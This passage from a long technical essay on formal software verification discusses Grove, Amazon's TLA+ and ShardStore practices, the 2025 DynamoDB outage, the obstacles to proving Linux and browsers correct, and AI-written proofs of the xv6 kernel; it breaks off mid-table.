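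Grove is based on *separation logic*, in which a statement about memory also specifies who may access it. "x ↦ v" means that location x contains v and that only the thread holding this statement may access x. A developer can therefore reason about one thread without considering what the others do. Other statements express facts that anyone may share. For example, vKV numbers its successive groups of servers, and "the current number is at least 7" stays true because the numbers never go down. On an unreliable network, a server may run the same request twice. The first run would use up any exclusive right in the request's precondition, so the precondition may contain only facts that can be copied.

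Grove can also handle *leases*, which are promises with an expiry time. In vKV, a central service promises each server that the group will not change for, say, a second. During that time, the server can answer read requests without consulting the others. A server might check its lease, pause, and send its answer after the lease has expired and a new group has accepted further changes. The answer is still correct, because linearizability requires only that it be right at some moment between the request and the reply. The proof uses the moment when the server reads the clock. If the lease is valid then, the group cannot yet have changed, and the client is already waiting for its answer.

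Clocks on different machines disagree, so the server gets a range that should contain the true time. It uses the lease only if the latest time in that range is before the lease expires. The theorem assumes that the range contains the true time. If a clock is wrong by more than the stated margin, a server may return old data without contradicting the proof.

The proofs are about 12 times as long as the code. On one processor core and without copies on other machines, vKV handles 67 to 73% as many requests as Redis. Going from one server to three raised its throughput on a workload of 95% reads from 463,491 to 816,252 requests a second. Grove cannot prove liveness. IronRSL has a liveness proof, but its servers cannot recover from a crash that wipes their memory.

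## Amazon's cloud services: proving designs and selected parts

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out storage and computing power that many companies use to run their websites and applications. Its systems are far larger than IronFleet or vKV, and its engineers change them constantly. The engineers have checked designs with a model checker since 2011, and later they also tested some code against formal models. They reserve proof for small components where an error would do particular harm, and do not try to prove whole services correct down to the code.

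### A storage service in four variables

Many of these designs are written in TLA+, Leslie Lamport's specification language, which comes with a model checker called TLC. A TLA+ model has variables, a starting state and a set of permitted steps. As a small example, take a service that keeps data on three servers, and follow one new value through it. The variable h1 is 1 if server 1 holds the value and 0 if not, and h2 and h3 do the same for the other servers. The variable a becomes 1 when the service tells the customer that the value is safe. All four start at 0, and three kinds of step are possible:

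- *Store:* a server stores the value.
- *Acknowledge:* if at least two servers hold the value, a becomes 1.
- *Replace:* a server breaks down, and an empty one takes its place and copies the data of one of the other two.

In TLA+ each step is a formula about the values before and after it, with a prime marking the values after. "Acknowledge" looks like this, where ∧ means "and":

h1 + h2 + h3 ≥ 2 ∧ a′ = 1 ∧ h1′ = h1 ∧ h2′ = h2 ∧ h3′ = h3

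A customer who reads the data asks any two servers and takes the newer answer. At least one of them must hold the new value once the service has acknowledged it, so the invariant is

a = 1 ⟹ h1 + h2 + h3 ≥ 2

TLC tries the steps in every possible order and finds a violation after four of them:

| Step | h1 | h2 | h3 | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Server 1 stores the value | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
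| Server 2 stores the value | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The service acknowledges it | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Server 1 is replaced and copies from server 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A customer who now asks servers 1 and 3 gets the old data. To fix this, the new server copies from both of the others and keeps whatever is newer. If two servers held the value before the breakdown, at least one of them remains, and the new server gets the value from it. With this fix, TLC reaches 12 of the 16 states that the four variables allow and finds no violation.

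In this model, failing and copying are a single step. Real copying takes time, and a second server may fail before the copying finishes. If the engineer splits "replace" into two steps, TLC finds a run in which servers 1 and 2 fail one after the other and the value is lost. Treating too much as one step can therefore hide an error from the checker.

### What Amazon reported in 2015

In January 2012 Amazon launched DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. Tim Rath, who created its replication mechanism, had tested the code while a simulated network lost, repeated and reordered messages. He had also found several bugs by writing detailed informal proofs. Then he learned TLA+ and wrote a specification in a couple of weeks. According to *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015), TLC ran on ten machines and found that the database could lose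 data if a certain sequence of failures and recoveries overlapped with other work. Reviews and tests had missed the bug, which took at least 35 steps to appear.

*Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the same account, lists six components with specifications of 102 to 939 lines. Five of the specifications revealed a total of ten bugs. The sixth, for part of a lock manager, missed a liveness bug because the engineers had checked only safety. In another case, a bug in an algorithm had come to light only after months of testing. Bogdan Munteanu spent two weeks learning TLA+ and modelling the algorithm, and TLC found the bug in seconds. It then showed that the fix, which the team had already reviewed, failed in a different run.

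The engineers answered "we do not know" when colleagues asked how they knew that the code implemented the checked design. TLC also checks only a model of limited size, though Rath's team judged it large enough to give high confidence. The reported figures come from people who were promoting the method inside the company, and outsiders cannot check the bug counts because the papers print none of the specifications. The DynamoDB case is still fairly strong evidence, because the design had already been through the other techniques.

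AWS (2023) counted more than 100 TLA+ models in its code repositories. But many engineers had struggled with the language, which looks more like mathematics than programming. *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services*, the company's 2025 account, describes how teams turned to P, a language that represents a design as a set of state machines that send each other messages. Amazon used P to check the design when S3, its main storage service, began to guarantee that a read always returns the latest write. In 2023 the P team added PObserve, which compares the logs of a running system with the P specification. This helps check whether the code follows the design, but it can only catch deviations that occur in a logged run.

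### ShardStore and its reference models

For one part of S3, the engineers went further and checked the code itself. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) describes ShardStore, the program that puts customers' data on disks. ShardStore had 44,048 lines of Rust and held hundreds of petabytes while Amazon was still introducing it.

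The specification consists of *reference models*, simple programs that should return the same results as the real components. ShardStore's index, for example, uses a complex structure on disk to record where each piece of data is stored, while its reference model is an ordinary table in memory. The reference models total only 450 lines.

A test generates a random series of operations, such as storing, reading, reclaiming disk space and restarting. It applies each one to both the real index and the table, then compares the answers and the contents. Reclaiming space and restarting don't change the table, so any change they make to the contents of the real index is an error. Reads with random keys would nearly always find nothing, so the tests favour keys stored earlier. The team ran tens of millions of series before each release. When a series fails, the tool removes operations as long as the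 failure remains. It cut one failing series from 61 operations to 6.

The comparison must be weaker after a crash, because a crash may legitimately destroy data that had not yet reached the disk. Each write in ShardStore returns an object that reports whether the data is safely stored. After a simulated crash, every write reported as safe must still be readable, unless a later one has replaced it. After an orderly shutdown, every write must be reported as safe. Without this second requirement, a store that never reported any write as safe would pass.

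One bug found this way could make ShardStore lose a record it had reported as safe. Each record on disk starts with a two-byte marker and a random identifier, and the identifier appears again at the end. The bug could occur when the last bytes of a record spilled onto a new page and a crash lost that page. After the restart, ShardStore would write the next record there, starting with the marker. If the lost bytes happened to be the same as the marker, the old record would look complete again. The program that reclaims space would then skip past the start of the new record and discard the new record. A developer found the bug before submitting the change for review.

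The team used two tools to check operations that run at the same time. Loom explores all the orderings of a small piece of code, and Shuttle tries random orderings of larger tests, some with more than a million steps. Loom found a bug in which one task wrote new index data to disk but had not yet recorded its location. Another task, which was reclaiming space, deleted the data because nothing referred to it. The fix was to lock that part of the disk until the location had been recorded.

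The checks kept 16 problems out of the running service: five in ordinary operation, five involving crashes and six involving concurrency. Two of the 16 were mistakes in the reference models, not in ShardStore. Bornholt and colleagues don't count bugs that developers caught on their own machines, and they had no similar project to compare with theirs that didn't use these methods.

The ShardStore team considered full verification impractical for a storage system of this size and complexity. One verified key-value store had needed seven lines of proof per line of code. At that ratio ShardStore would have needed more than 300,000 lines of proof, and its code changed constantly. The team's models and checks came to only 20% of the size of the implementation. Two specialists worked on the checks for nine months and a third for three months. Engineers with no experience in formal methods then took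 over most of the work, which they could do because the models were written in Rust. The models also served as stand-ins for real components in other tests.

In exchange, the team accepted that the checks can miss bugs. A human reviewer caught one bug that the checks had missed because every test used a cache so large that the code for handling a missing entry rarely ran. The team had no effective way to check crashes during simultaneous operations, and it left speed and availability to other methods.

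### Where Amazon uses proof

Access policies, which customers write to specify who may do what with their data, are much easier to verify because each is short and has an exact meaning. Amazon's tool Zelkova translates policies into formulas for an SMT solver. Suppose a company wants to admit only requests that come from its office network and from a signed-in user, but someone writes "or" instead of "and". The solver can search for a request that the written policy allows but the intended one forbids, and it finds one from a signed-in user at home. If the solver reports that no such request exists, the result holds for every possible request. The analysis depends on someone stating the intention correctly, and it does not check the code that enforces the policy.

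Cedar, a policy language that Amazon introduced in 2023, also addresses enforcement. Its designers wrote an implementation in Dafny, the language of IronFleet, and proved security properties of it, such as that a rule forbidding a request overrides any rule permitting it. The production version is a separate program in Rust, and *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* reports tests of it but no proof. The team runs both programs on the same inputs and compares their decisions. This resembles the ShardStore method, except that properties of the reference program have been proved. The Rust version could still decide wrongly on an input that the tests never try.

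Amazon also applied a proof tool for Rust programs to Firecracker, which runs customers' virtual machines. The proofs cover key properties of the emulated devices, such as network cards, that a hostile customer might use to try to break out of a virtual machine.

Testing is particularly weak for programs that add random noise. *Differential privacy* protects people in published statistics by adding noise, so that the result would be almost as likely if any one person's data were missing. Suppose the true count of people with an illness is 101 with Anna's record and 100 without it, and the probability of adding a whole number z is proportional to e^(−ε|z|). Removing Anna's record then changes the probability of publishing any number t by at most a factor of e^ε, because |t − 100| and |t − 101| differ by 1. With ε = 0.1, that is a change of about 10%.

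The guarantee needs exactly this distribution. If rounding made some result possible with a count of 101 but impossible with 100, seeing that result would prove that Anna was in the data. Researchers have broken real systems by exploiting such flaws in floating-point arithmetic, and testing may never reveal a flaw that affects only very rare outputs. SampCert, by Jean-Baptiste Tristan, contains programs that draw this kind of noise, with proofs in Lean that their distributions are right. According to June 2026 slides from the organisation that develops Lean, SampCert has more than 12,000 lines of proof and draws one kind of noise more than twice as fast as a widely known unverified library, and Amazon uses it in Clean Rooms, a service for analysing data that several companies share. Lean's creator also works for Amazon, so this is not an outside assessment. Users still have to trust the tool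 that turns the Lean programs into the code that runs, and the source of the random bits.

### The outage of October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, the name that programs use to reach DynamoDB in Amazon's Northern Virginia region stopped leading to any address. The disruption to AWS services there lasted more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces it to the automation that updates the address records. A program called the Planner regularly issues a new plan of addresses, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the current one.

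One Enactor made this check and was then delayed for an unusually long time. Meanwhile, another installed a much newer plan and began deleting very old ones. The slow Enactor then installed its old plan over the new one, relying on the outdated result of its check. The clean-up deleted that old plan, which was now in use, and with it every address. ShardStore's bug was similar in that one task deleted something that another was just putting into use.

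A model checker can find this error. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025), by an outsider who already knew what to look for, includes the invariant that the active plan is never deleted. TLC found no violation when the model treated an Enactor's work as a single step, but it found one after the author split the work into receiving, applying and cleaning up.

Amazon had not modelled this part of DynamoDB beforehand. Craig Howard, one of its engineers, said in a talk that Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025* that the team thought several Enactors could safely work at once, and had added locks mainly to make the system easier to reason about. According to Surfing Complexity's *AWS reinvent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025), the team built a TLA+ model after the outage and found that the error was not in the original design but had been introduced by later changes.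 To catch it with a model, the engineers would therefore have had to update the model with each change, rather than check it only at design time.

The rest of the outage was a kind of failure that Amazon's engineers had said in 2015 they could not model. The system that manages the physical servers behind Amazon's virtual machines holds a lease on each server and needs DynamoDB to renew it. When DynamoDB came back after two and a half hours, so many leases had expired that attempts to renew them timed out, and the retries made the queue longer. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart machines, which took until 5:28 in the morning. Such a collapse can happen without any single step breaking a rule of the design. Amazon's 2025 account ranks these failures among the main causes of downtime in cloud systems. The company's engineers study them with simulation tools that they describe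 as still at an early stage.

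## Why the software of the internet stayed unverified

Much of Amazon's cloud runs on Linux, and people usually reach the services on it through a web browser. Apart from some small parts, nobody has proved the Linux kernel or a browser such as Chrome or Firefox correct, although both constantly handle data from untrusted sources. The usual explanations are that a proof is impossible, that it costs too much, that nobody can say what "correct" would mean, or that nobody would pay for it. Language models that write proofs could remove some of these obstacles but would leave others in place, so it matters which explanations hold for Linux and browsers.

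### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem about properties of what programs compute, such as "returns 0 on every input". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether the program has that property. Some people think this theoretical result rules out proving software correct.

The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program P and input x, whether P eventually stops on x. Suppose a procedure D could always determine whether a program returns 0 on every input. For any P and x, let Q be a program that ignores its input, runs P on x, and then returns 0. Q returns 0 on every input if P stops on x, and otherwise never returns anything. D's answer about Q would therefore settle whether P stops on x, which Turing had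 shown to be impossible. A similar construction works for the other properties.

The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but Linux is only one program. The seL4 team proved that every call to its kernel finishes, even though no procedure can decide this for every program. A program could in principle behave correctly without any proof that it does. But programmers usually have reasons for thinking that their code works, and they can change the code if a proof becomes too awkward.

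The theorem does limit automatic tools. A tool that never accepts a bad program must reject some good ones or sometimes fail to answer. Linux contains such a tool. Users can load small programs, in a format called BPF, into the running kernel, which first checks that they can neither touch forbidden memory nor run forever. It rejects some harmless programs because it cannot establish that they are safe, and programmers have to rewrite them. Better tools would reject fewer harmless programs, but could never eliminate the problem. This inconveniences programmers but doesn't explain why Linux has no proof.

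### The price of a proof for Linux

Cost is a more serious explanation. seL4 and its correctness proof cost $362 per line of code, and Klein and colleagues estimated $127 per line for a second kernel built with the existing tools. Linux is far larger. A test version from June 2026 had 19.6 million lines of C, excluding header files, comments and blank lines, according to sk's *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*. The table applies seL4's figures to that number as an illustration, not a forecast.

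| Assumption | Person-years | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Every line costs what seL4's did | 51,000 | $7.1 billion |
| Every line costs what a second kernel's would | 18,000 | $2.5 billion |
| Proof effort grows with the square of the code's size | 56 million | $7.8 trillion |

The first two rows are simple multiplication. They overstate the cost of proving Linux correct by including the cost of writing the code, which Linux already has. They also understate it by spreading the cost over all 8,700 lines of seL4's C, when the proof covered only 7,500, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*. A few billion dollars is a lot of money, but the companies that depend on Linux could probably pay it between them. For comparison, rewriting Linux from scratch would cost $1.47 billion, according to a standard cost model.

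The third row is based on measurements of seL4's proofs, which Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, combined into one argument:

1. For each kernel call, the length of the C code grows in proportion to the length of its specification.
2. The effort of writing a proof grows in proportion to the proof's length, as Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014), in *Productivity for proof engineering*, found.
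3. The length of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement it proves.

The third finding, from Matichuk, Murray and colleagues' *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (2015), is that the length of a proof grows roughly with the square of the size of the statement being proved. The study measured size by the number of different definitions a statement involves, so a statement with 200 definitions would need about four times as much proof as one with 100. It examined 15,018 lemmas, the intermediate theorems of a large proof, from seL4 and two other large software proofs, totalling about 215,000 lines. The pattern held within each project, although some projects needed far more proof than others for a statement of the same size.

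In *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on his blog microkerneldude, Heiser explains why he finds this result intuitive. The work of proving an invariant depends on how much data the invariant concerns and how much code can change that data. Verifying a kernel with 10 operations and 10 invariants takes 100 arguments, each showing that one operation preserves one invariant, and doubling both numbers raises the total to 400.

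Linux has about 2,250 times as much C code as seL4, and the square of 2,250 is about 5.1 million. Multiplying that by the 11 person-years spent on seL4's proof, excluding work on the reusable tools, gives the 56 million person-years in the table.

There are good reasons to distrust this number. It comes from extending a pattern thousands of times beyond the data, and the pattern concerns single lemmas, not whole systems. The researchers also had to leave out definitions that a statement mentions but its proof never uses before they could see the pattern clearly. Klein, Andronick and colleagues report that a later study of about 200 entries in a public archive of Isabelle proofs found a good fit in only about 50, though proofs about software were prominent among the best fits.

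The estimate also treats Linux as one indivisible block. If the cost is proportional to S², where S is the size of the specification, then dividing the system into k independent parts of equal size reduces it to

k × (S/k)² = S²/k

If Linux consisted of 2,250 separate parts, each as large as seL4, the proof would take about 25,000 person-years, which is close to the first two rows. Heiser warns that this is greatly simplified, because the specifications of the parts usually add up to more than the specification of the whole, and someone must also prove that the parts work together. Still, the range from 25,000 to 56 million person-years suggests that the effort depends much more on how independent the parts are than on the number of lines. Much of Linux ought to be separable. The driver for AMD's graphics chips alone has about 6.35 million lines, some of which are generated lists of hardware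 registers, and it has little to do with the file systems. But all of this code runs with full privileges in the same memory, so a proof about the file systems would first have to show that the graphics driver leaves their data alone.

A cheaper plan is to prove only a small core correct and keep the rest from doing harm, as Boeing's engineers did on the helicopter. *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014) recommended this for systems with millions of lines, of which only a few tens of thousands would need a proof. At its estimate of about $200 a line, proving 30,000 lines would cost $6 million. The paper, which came from seL4's developers and a company that sold such systems, declared that affordability was "no longer a barrier to security". Twelve years later, most servers and Android phones still run Linux with its drivers inside the kernel. The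 price of the proof can't be the whole explanation. Moving the drivers out of the kernel would also have meant redesigning a great deal of working software.

### No agreed specification

A proof needs a specification, and even a sorting function is harder to specify than it looks. Heiser first considers requiring only that the result be a list of the same length in increasing order. A function that returns 0, 1, 2 and so on would pass. Requiring every number in the result to occur in the input rules this out, but still allows the function to turn [1, 0, 1] into [0, 0, 1]. The specification must also require each number to appear equally often in both lists. Each added requirement lengthens the specification and the proof without changing the code. Heiser therefore rejects comparing projects by lines of proof per line of code. seL4's ratio is high partly because its specification is longer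 than those of the systems people compare it with.

The nearest thing a browser has to a specification is a collection of web standards, written mostly in English prose. Their editors change them continually, and they leave some choices to the browser. Many web pages also contain mistakes, and users expect the browser to display them anyway. Linux has no complete specification either. Its developers have a rule that a new version must not break programs that worked on the old one, even programs that relied on unintended behavior, so in effect the specification includes any behavior that some program depends on.

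A specification of all this would also be too long to check. seL4 has 4,900 lines of specification for 8,500 lines of code, by Heiser's count. At that ratio, a specification of Linux would have about 11 million lines, and nobody could tell by reading them whether they describe the right system. The seL4 team addressed this problem by proving short security properties about its specification.

Even with better proof tools, people still have to decide what a browser should do. But the tools can prove narrower properties that everyone agrees on, such as that the browser never reads outside an array. These properties need very little specification, and a large share of serious attacks rely on violating them.

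### Code that changes every day

Linux developers release a new version every nine or ten weeks. In *Development statistics for 6.19*, Corbet (2026) counted 14,344 changes from 2,141 developers in the February 2026 version. According to Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage*, the number had risen by October to 18,765 changes from 3,021 developers, which is more than 250 changes a day.

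Even for seL4, one small change took a person-year of proof repairs. Gerwin Klein (2015) told the kernel's users on a mailing list that the work was significant but sustainable. The team tried to choose changes that fitted the way seL4 works, and some experimental features stayed on a separate branch for a long time because they needed more work before anyone could verify them. Linux maintainers can't be so selective, because manufacturers want support for new hardware as soon as it goes on sale.

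Better tools could largely remove this obstacle. If a program could repair the proof within minutes of each change, daily changes would matter much less. People would still have to decide whether the old specification is wrong when a change intentionally breaks it.

### C and shared memory

Almost all of Linux is written in C, where a write through a pointer may change any variable in memory. To prove the echo server's loop in C, one must also show that the array `out` doesn't overlap `len` in memory. Otherwise the copying could change `len`, the limit that keeps it safe.

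Several threads make this harder. Suppose the server checks that n ≤ len, and another thread then increases n before the loop starts. The server leaks memory even though the check was correct. Every invariant must therefore still hold after any step that another thread might take at that moment. seL4's designers avoided most of this by keeping to one processor core, but Linux has to use many at once to be fast enough for large servers. Browsers also translate JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, into machine code while a page is running. A proof about the browser's source code doesn't cover that new code unless it also covers the translator, as CompCert's proof does.

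All of this is possible in principle. Grove's proofs already cover threads that share memory, and better tools could automate much of the tedious work. A safer language can avoid part of the problem.

### Components with many owners

When someone opens a bank's website, the request passes through a browser, an operating system, drivers, network equipment and the bank's own software on rented servers. Different organisations make these parts, and each makes assumptions about the others. Most of the bugs in the verified distributed systems occurred at such boundaries, where proven code interacted with code that behaved differently from the model.

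Even proofs of neighbouring parts may not fit together. *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*, an article by the verification company Galois, counts dozens of incompatible formal definitions of C, of computer memory and of parallel execution. Heiser's doubt about using CompCert for seL4 concerned this kind of incompatibility. Better tools could help by translating proofs from one definition to another, or by making it easier to redo them under a common one.

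*Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs* (Saxe, 2026) argues that when a system's parts belong to organisations that keep their code from one another, nobody can fully verify it without making dangerous simplifications. A supplier could publish a precise statement of what its component does and keep the code secret, but its customers couldn't check for themselves the proof that the code matches the statement.

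### Attackers, settings and users

Hostile input is a reason to want a proof, and proofs handle it well unless an attack exploits something the proof's model leaves out, as Spectre did.

Software with many options is harder to prove correct because each combination can produce a different program that needs proof. Linux has thousands of build options, and just 20 independent yes-or-no options give more than a million different kernels. In 2024, seL4 had proofs for 18 of its 32 configurations. Tools could reduce the work by treating options as symbols and proving many versions at once, but an administrator could still choose a setting that lets everyone in.

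No such tool covers what users do. If someone types a password into a convincing copy of a bank's website, the browser has worked correctly. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Now Finds the Bugs Faster Than We Can Fix Them*, Verizon's annual study for 2026 found that attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of breaches. This was the most common way in, but most of the other breaches would still have been possible with flawless software.

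### Experts, buyers and liability

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) offers a "wild guess" that a few hundred people in the world can write proofs like seL4's. At the lowest estimate in the table, the work would take 300 such people 60 years. A tool that writes proofs would remove this obstacle more directly than it would remove the others.

Other obstacles were economic. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the example of second-hand cars to show how a market can fail when buyers can't judge quality. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, later applied the idea to software. Suppose a carefully built program is worth $100 to a customer and a careless one $40, and half of the programs on sale are careful. Customers who can't tell them apart will pay at most $70, the average value. If the careful program costs $80 to make, its maker can't cover that cost and stops selling it,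 so only careless programs remain. Digital's cancelled kernel had met a similar lack of demand. Customers don't pay for browsers at all, so better quality can't raise the price.

Vendors also bear little of the damage from bugs. Software licences commonly exclude liability for faults, and Linux's licence offers no warranty. Kleppmann describes bugs as a cost borne by users rather than the developer. Suppose a proof costs $3 million and would prevent $50 million of damage, of which the vendor would bear 2%. Society as a whole would benefit from the proof, but the vendor would spend $3 million to save $1 million.

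Tougher liability would change this calculation. The European Union's new product liability law, which applies to products sold from December 2026, counts software as a product, though it exempts free software supplied outside a business. Cheaper proof would change it too. If the proof cost $300,000, the same vendor would save money by paying for it, even if the law stayed the same. Customers who understood the theorem could also judge the software's quality by running the proof checker themselves.

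### What developers did instead

Developers of Linux and browsers have therefore relied on finding and fixing bugs. Besides ordinary tests, they use *fuzzing*, in which a program feeds the software huge numbers of altered inputs, keeps those that reach new code, and alters them again. A memory checker runs alongside and reports any illegal access. Fuzzing can find a flaw like Heartbleed, but it has trouble with bugs that appear only under rare conditions. If a bug appears only when four particular bytes have the right values, a random guess will trigger it about once in four billion attempts.

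When someone finds a bug, the developers write a *patch*, a small change that corrects it, and users install the new version. This worked tolerably well while a skilled attacker needed weeks or months to find a flaw they could exploit. It also suited vendors, who could release software early and pay for repairs only when a bug became known.

Memory-safe languages prevent a large class of errors. Google's developers reviewed 912 serious bugs in Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, and attributed about 70% to unsafe use of memory. The compiler for Rust, one such language, tracks which part of a program may use each piece of memory and rejects code that might break the rules. This is a modest, automatic kind of proof, and as Rice's theorem requires, it also rejects some programs that would have been safe. Programmers can switch off some of the checks in marked sections of code. Rust also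 doesn't prevent a program from making a wrong decision with valid memory.

The best evidence for this approach comes from Android. Infosecurity Magazine reports that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024 because Google's developers wrote new code in safe languages and left most of the old code alone. Linux is following slowly. Alden (2026) reports in *The first half of the 7.0 merge window* that Rust in the kernel officially stopped being experimental in February. By sk's count from June, Linux had about 114,000 lines of Rust, less than 1% of the amount of C.

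### Patching in 2026

This strategy depends on repairs reaching users before attackers exploit the flaws. AI systems have made flaws much quicker to find. In the August 2025 final of a DARPA competition, seven automatic systems searched 54 million lines of code. They found 54 of 63 planted bugs and 18 that nobody had planted, and wrote patches for 43 of the planted ones. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and a task cost about $152.

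In 2026 the same methods reached widely used software. According to Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This*, the makers of Firefox used Claude Mythos and other models to find and fix 423 security bugs in a single month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. In Linux, Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the networking code, estimated that a third to a half of the 648 changes waiting for the next version looked like minor AI-driven fixes and clean-ups. "We are completely overwhelmed, of course," he wrote. AI is probably not behind all of the kernel's growth. Constantin (2026) notes in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest* that Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux, was half joking when he blamed AI for an unusually large test version, and that nobody had checked whether AI was the cause.

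Either repairs have become less reliable or people now examine them more closely. ITPro's *Hackers are using patches to create vulnerability ‘maps’* (2026) reports data from Terra Security, a security company, showing that the share of open-source fixes that needed another fix within 90 days rose from under 0.5% to 2.3% after March 2026. Terra did not attribute the rise directly to AI. Attackers can also learn from a patch where the flaw was, and many organisations take weeks to install it. *Minutes to break in, months to fix*, a security vendor's opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, cites an estimate by JP Morgan's private bank that the median time from the announcement of a flaw to its first use in an attack has fallen from about a year to about a day in five years. The figure is second-hand, and the vendor has something to sell. But even if the true time is a week, many systems would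 remain open for longer.

Galois argues that defenders are bound to lose such a race, because they have to find every bug and an attacker needs only one. Suppose, for example, that a program has 1,000 flaws and the defenders remove 95% of them. If an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each of the remaining 50, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9^50, or more than 99%.

But this assumes that the attacker's chances don't depend on what the defenders have already found. If both sides use similar models, they will tend to find the same bugs, and the rest will be hard for both to find. Developers can also run the models on new code before they release it, when no attacker has seen it. The makers of Firefox and Linux might therefore gain the advantage after a bad period. The outlook is worse for devices that nobody updates. Unlike a search, a proof also covers flaws that neither side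 has found yet, so far as the theorem applies to them.

### Kleppmann's forecast

Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, predicted in December 2025 that AI would bring formal verification into ordinary software engineering. He expects language models to write proofs with less and less human guidance, and the process to become fully automatic within a few years. The proof checker will reject any invalid steps the models produce. He also thinks demand for verification will grow, because people who let AI write their code will want a more reliable check than reading it all themselves.

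Since then, evidence in his favour has appeared quickly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced in October that Claude had proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. Several startups are working on similar tools. Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor and co-founder of one of them, &Truth, told the New York Times that something had become possible that was not possible before (Metz, *Cyber Defence*).

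Cheaper proofs may still not be enough for a program like Linux. If effort grows with the square of size, making proof a thousand times cheaper allows a system only about 32 times as large for the same money, because 32² is roughly 1,000. Starting from seL4, that means about 275,000 lines, or 1.4% of the C in Linux. Nobody knows whether proofs written by machines follow the same pattern. Dividing the system into independent parts would help as much as before, and the libraries in Anthropic's project are natural parts of this kind. The Ukrainian news agency РБК-Україна, in *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* ("Hidden errors in software"), notes that the proofs cover only single-threaded programs, so they avoid the difficulty that shared memory creates in Linux and in browsers.

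Kleppmann expects writing the specification to become the hard part, though he considers this far easier than writing the proof and believes AI could help by translating between formal and ordinary language. Saxe is more pessimistic because he thinks no specification completely captures what people want. Metz likewise points out that designers can't foresee everything real users will do.

How much this objection matters depends on which bugs cause the damage. If the 70% figure for Chromium is typical, most serious bugs in old C and C++ code violate a rule that needs almost no specification. Language models could prove the absence of such errors one component at a time, without anyone deciding what a browser should do. To that extent the forecast looks likely to come true, first for components with a narrow task, such as decoding an image or reading a compressed file. Kleppmann's larger hope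 is that programmers will state what they want and never look at the code, as they now ignore compiler output. This is much less likely for a whole browser, because somebody would first have to write down what it should do with every page on the web.

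## The xv6 kernel, verified with AI agents

xv6 is a small Unix-like operating system that MIT uses for teaching. Unlike the libraries in Anthropic's project, it does several things at once. Its kernel runs on up to eight processor cores, a timer can interrupt it in the middle of its own work, and its disk reads and writes memory directly. Kaashoek and Zeldovich published a machine-checked proof of xv6 in September 2026, in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, and revised it in October. AI agents wrote nearly all of the proof. Each agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, in this case a code repository and the proof assistant Rocq.

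The xv6 kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly. It is smaller than seL4 but includes a file system and a disk driver, which seL4 leaves to ordinary programs. Nobody designed xv6 with proof in mind, whereas seL4's designers deliberately avoided most concurrency.

### What may appear on the console

The main theorem concerns what someone outside the machine can observe. That means the moments when the power goes on and off, and the bytes that pass through the serial port to and from the user's console. The theorem defines which sequences of these events are possible. Some examples:

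- After `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a few listed errors. For instance, the shell may fail to start `echo` because memory has run out.
- Suppose the user types `echo again > f`, which writes "again" to a file, and then restarts the machine. The command `cat f | grep a`, which prints the lines of the file that contain an "a", must then give `again`.
- The command `echo xx > /sh` overwrites the shell itself. The theorem then promises nothing more about the console, but the kernel's own invariants still hold, so the user can't corrupt the kernel this way.
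- The command `seccomp xx` runs an unverified program that may not open files or kill other programs. It can still write to the console and could fake a prompt, so the theorem allows any output until the next restart. After that the full guarantee applies again.

All this holds even if the power fails halfway through an instruction. The theorem covers the kernel, the shell and six other small programs. It states a safety property, so a machine that never printed anything would also satisfy it. The authors respond that anyone can run xv6 and see that it prints.

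### One core at a time

Suppose several cores share a variable `count`, and each sometimes adds 1 to it. A core may need three instructions for this: load the value, add 1, and store the result. If two cores load 5 before either stores its result, both store 6 and one addition is lost. xv6 prevents this with a *spinlock*, a word in memory that is 0 when the lock is free and 1 when a core holds it. To acquire the lock, a core runs a single instruction that writes 1 to the word and returns the old value. It repeats this instruction until the old value is 0. To release the lock, the core writes 0 to the word.

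A direct proof would have to consider every order in which the cores' steps can interleave. *Concurrent separation logic* avoids this by tracking ownership of memory. As in Grove's proofs, the statement "count ↦ 5" means both that `count` is 5 and that the statement's holder has sole access to it. The logic has no rule for copying such a statement, so while the proof about one core holds it, that proof can ignore the other cores when reasoning about the three instructions.

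The lock word itself can't belong to one core, because every core has to be able to reach it. It belongs to an invariant:

(lock ↦ 0 ∗ count ↦ v) ∨ lock ↦ 1

Here ∗ means "and, in a separate piece of memory", ∨ means "or", and v can be any number. A proof may use what the invariant owns only during one indivisible instruction, and must make the invariant true again by the end of it. With two cores, ownership moves like this:

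| Step | Lock word | Owner of `count` |
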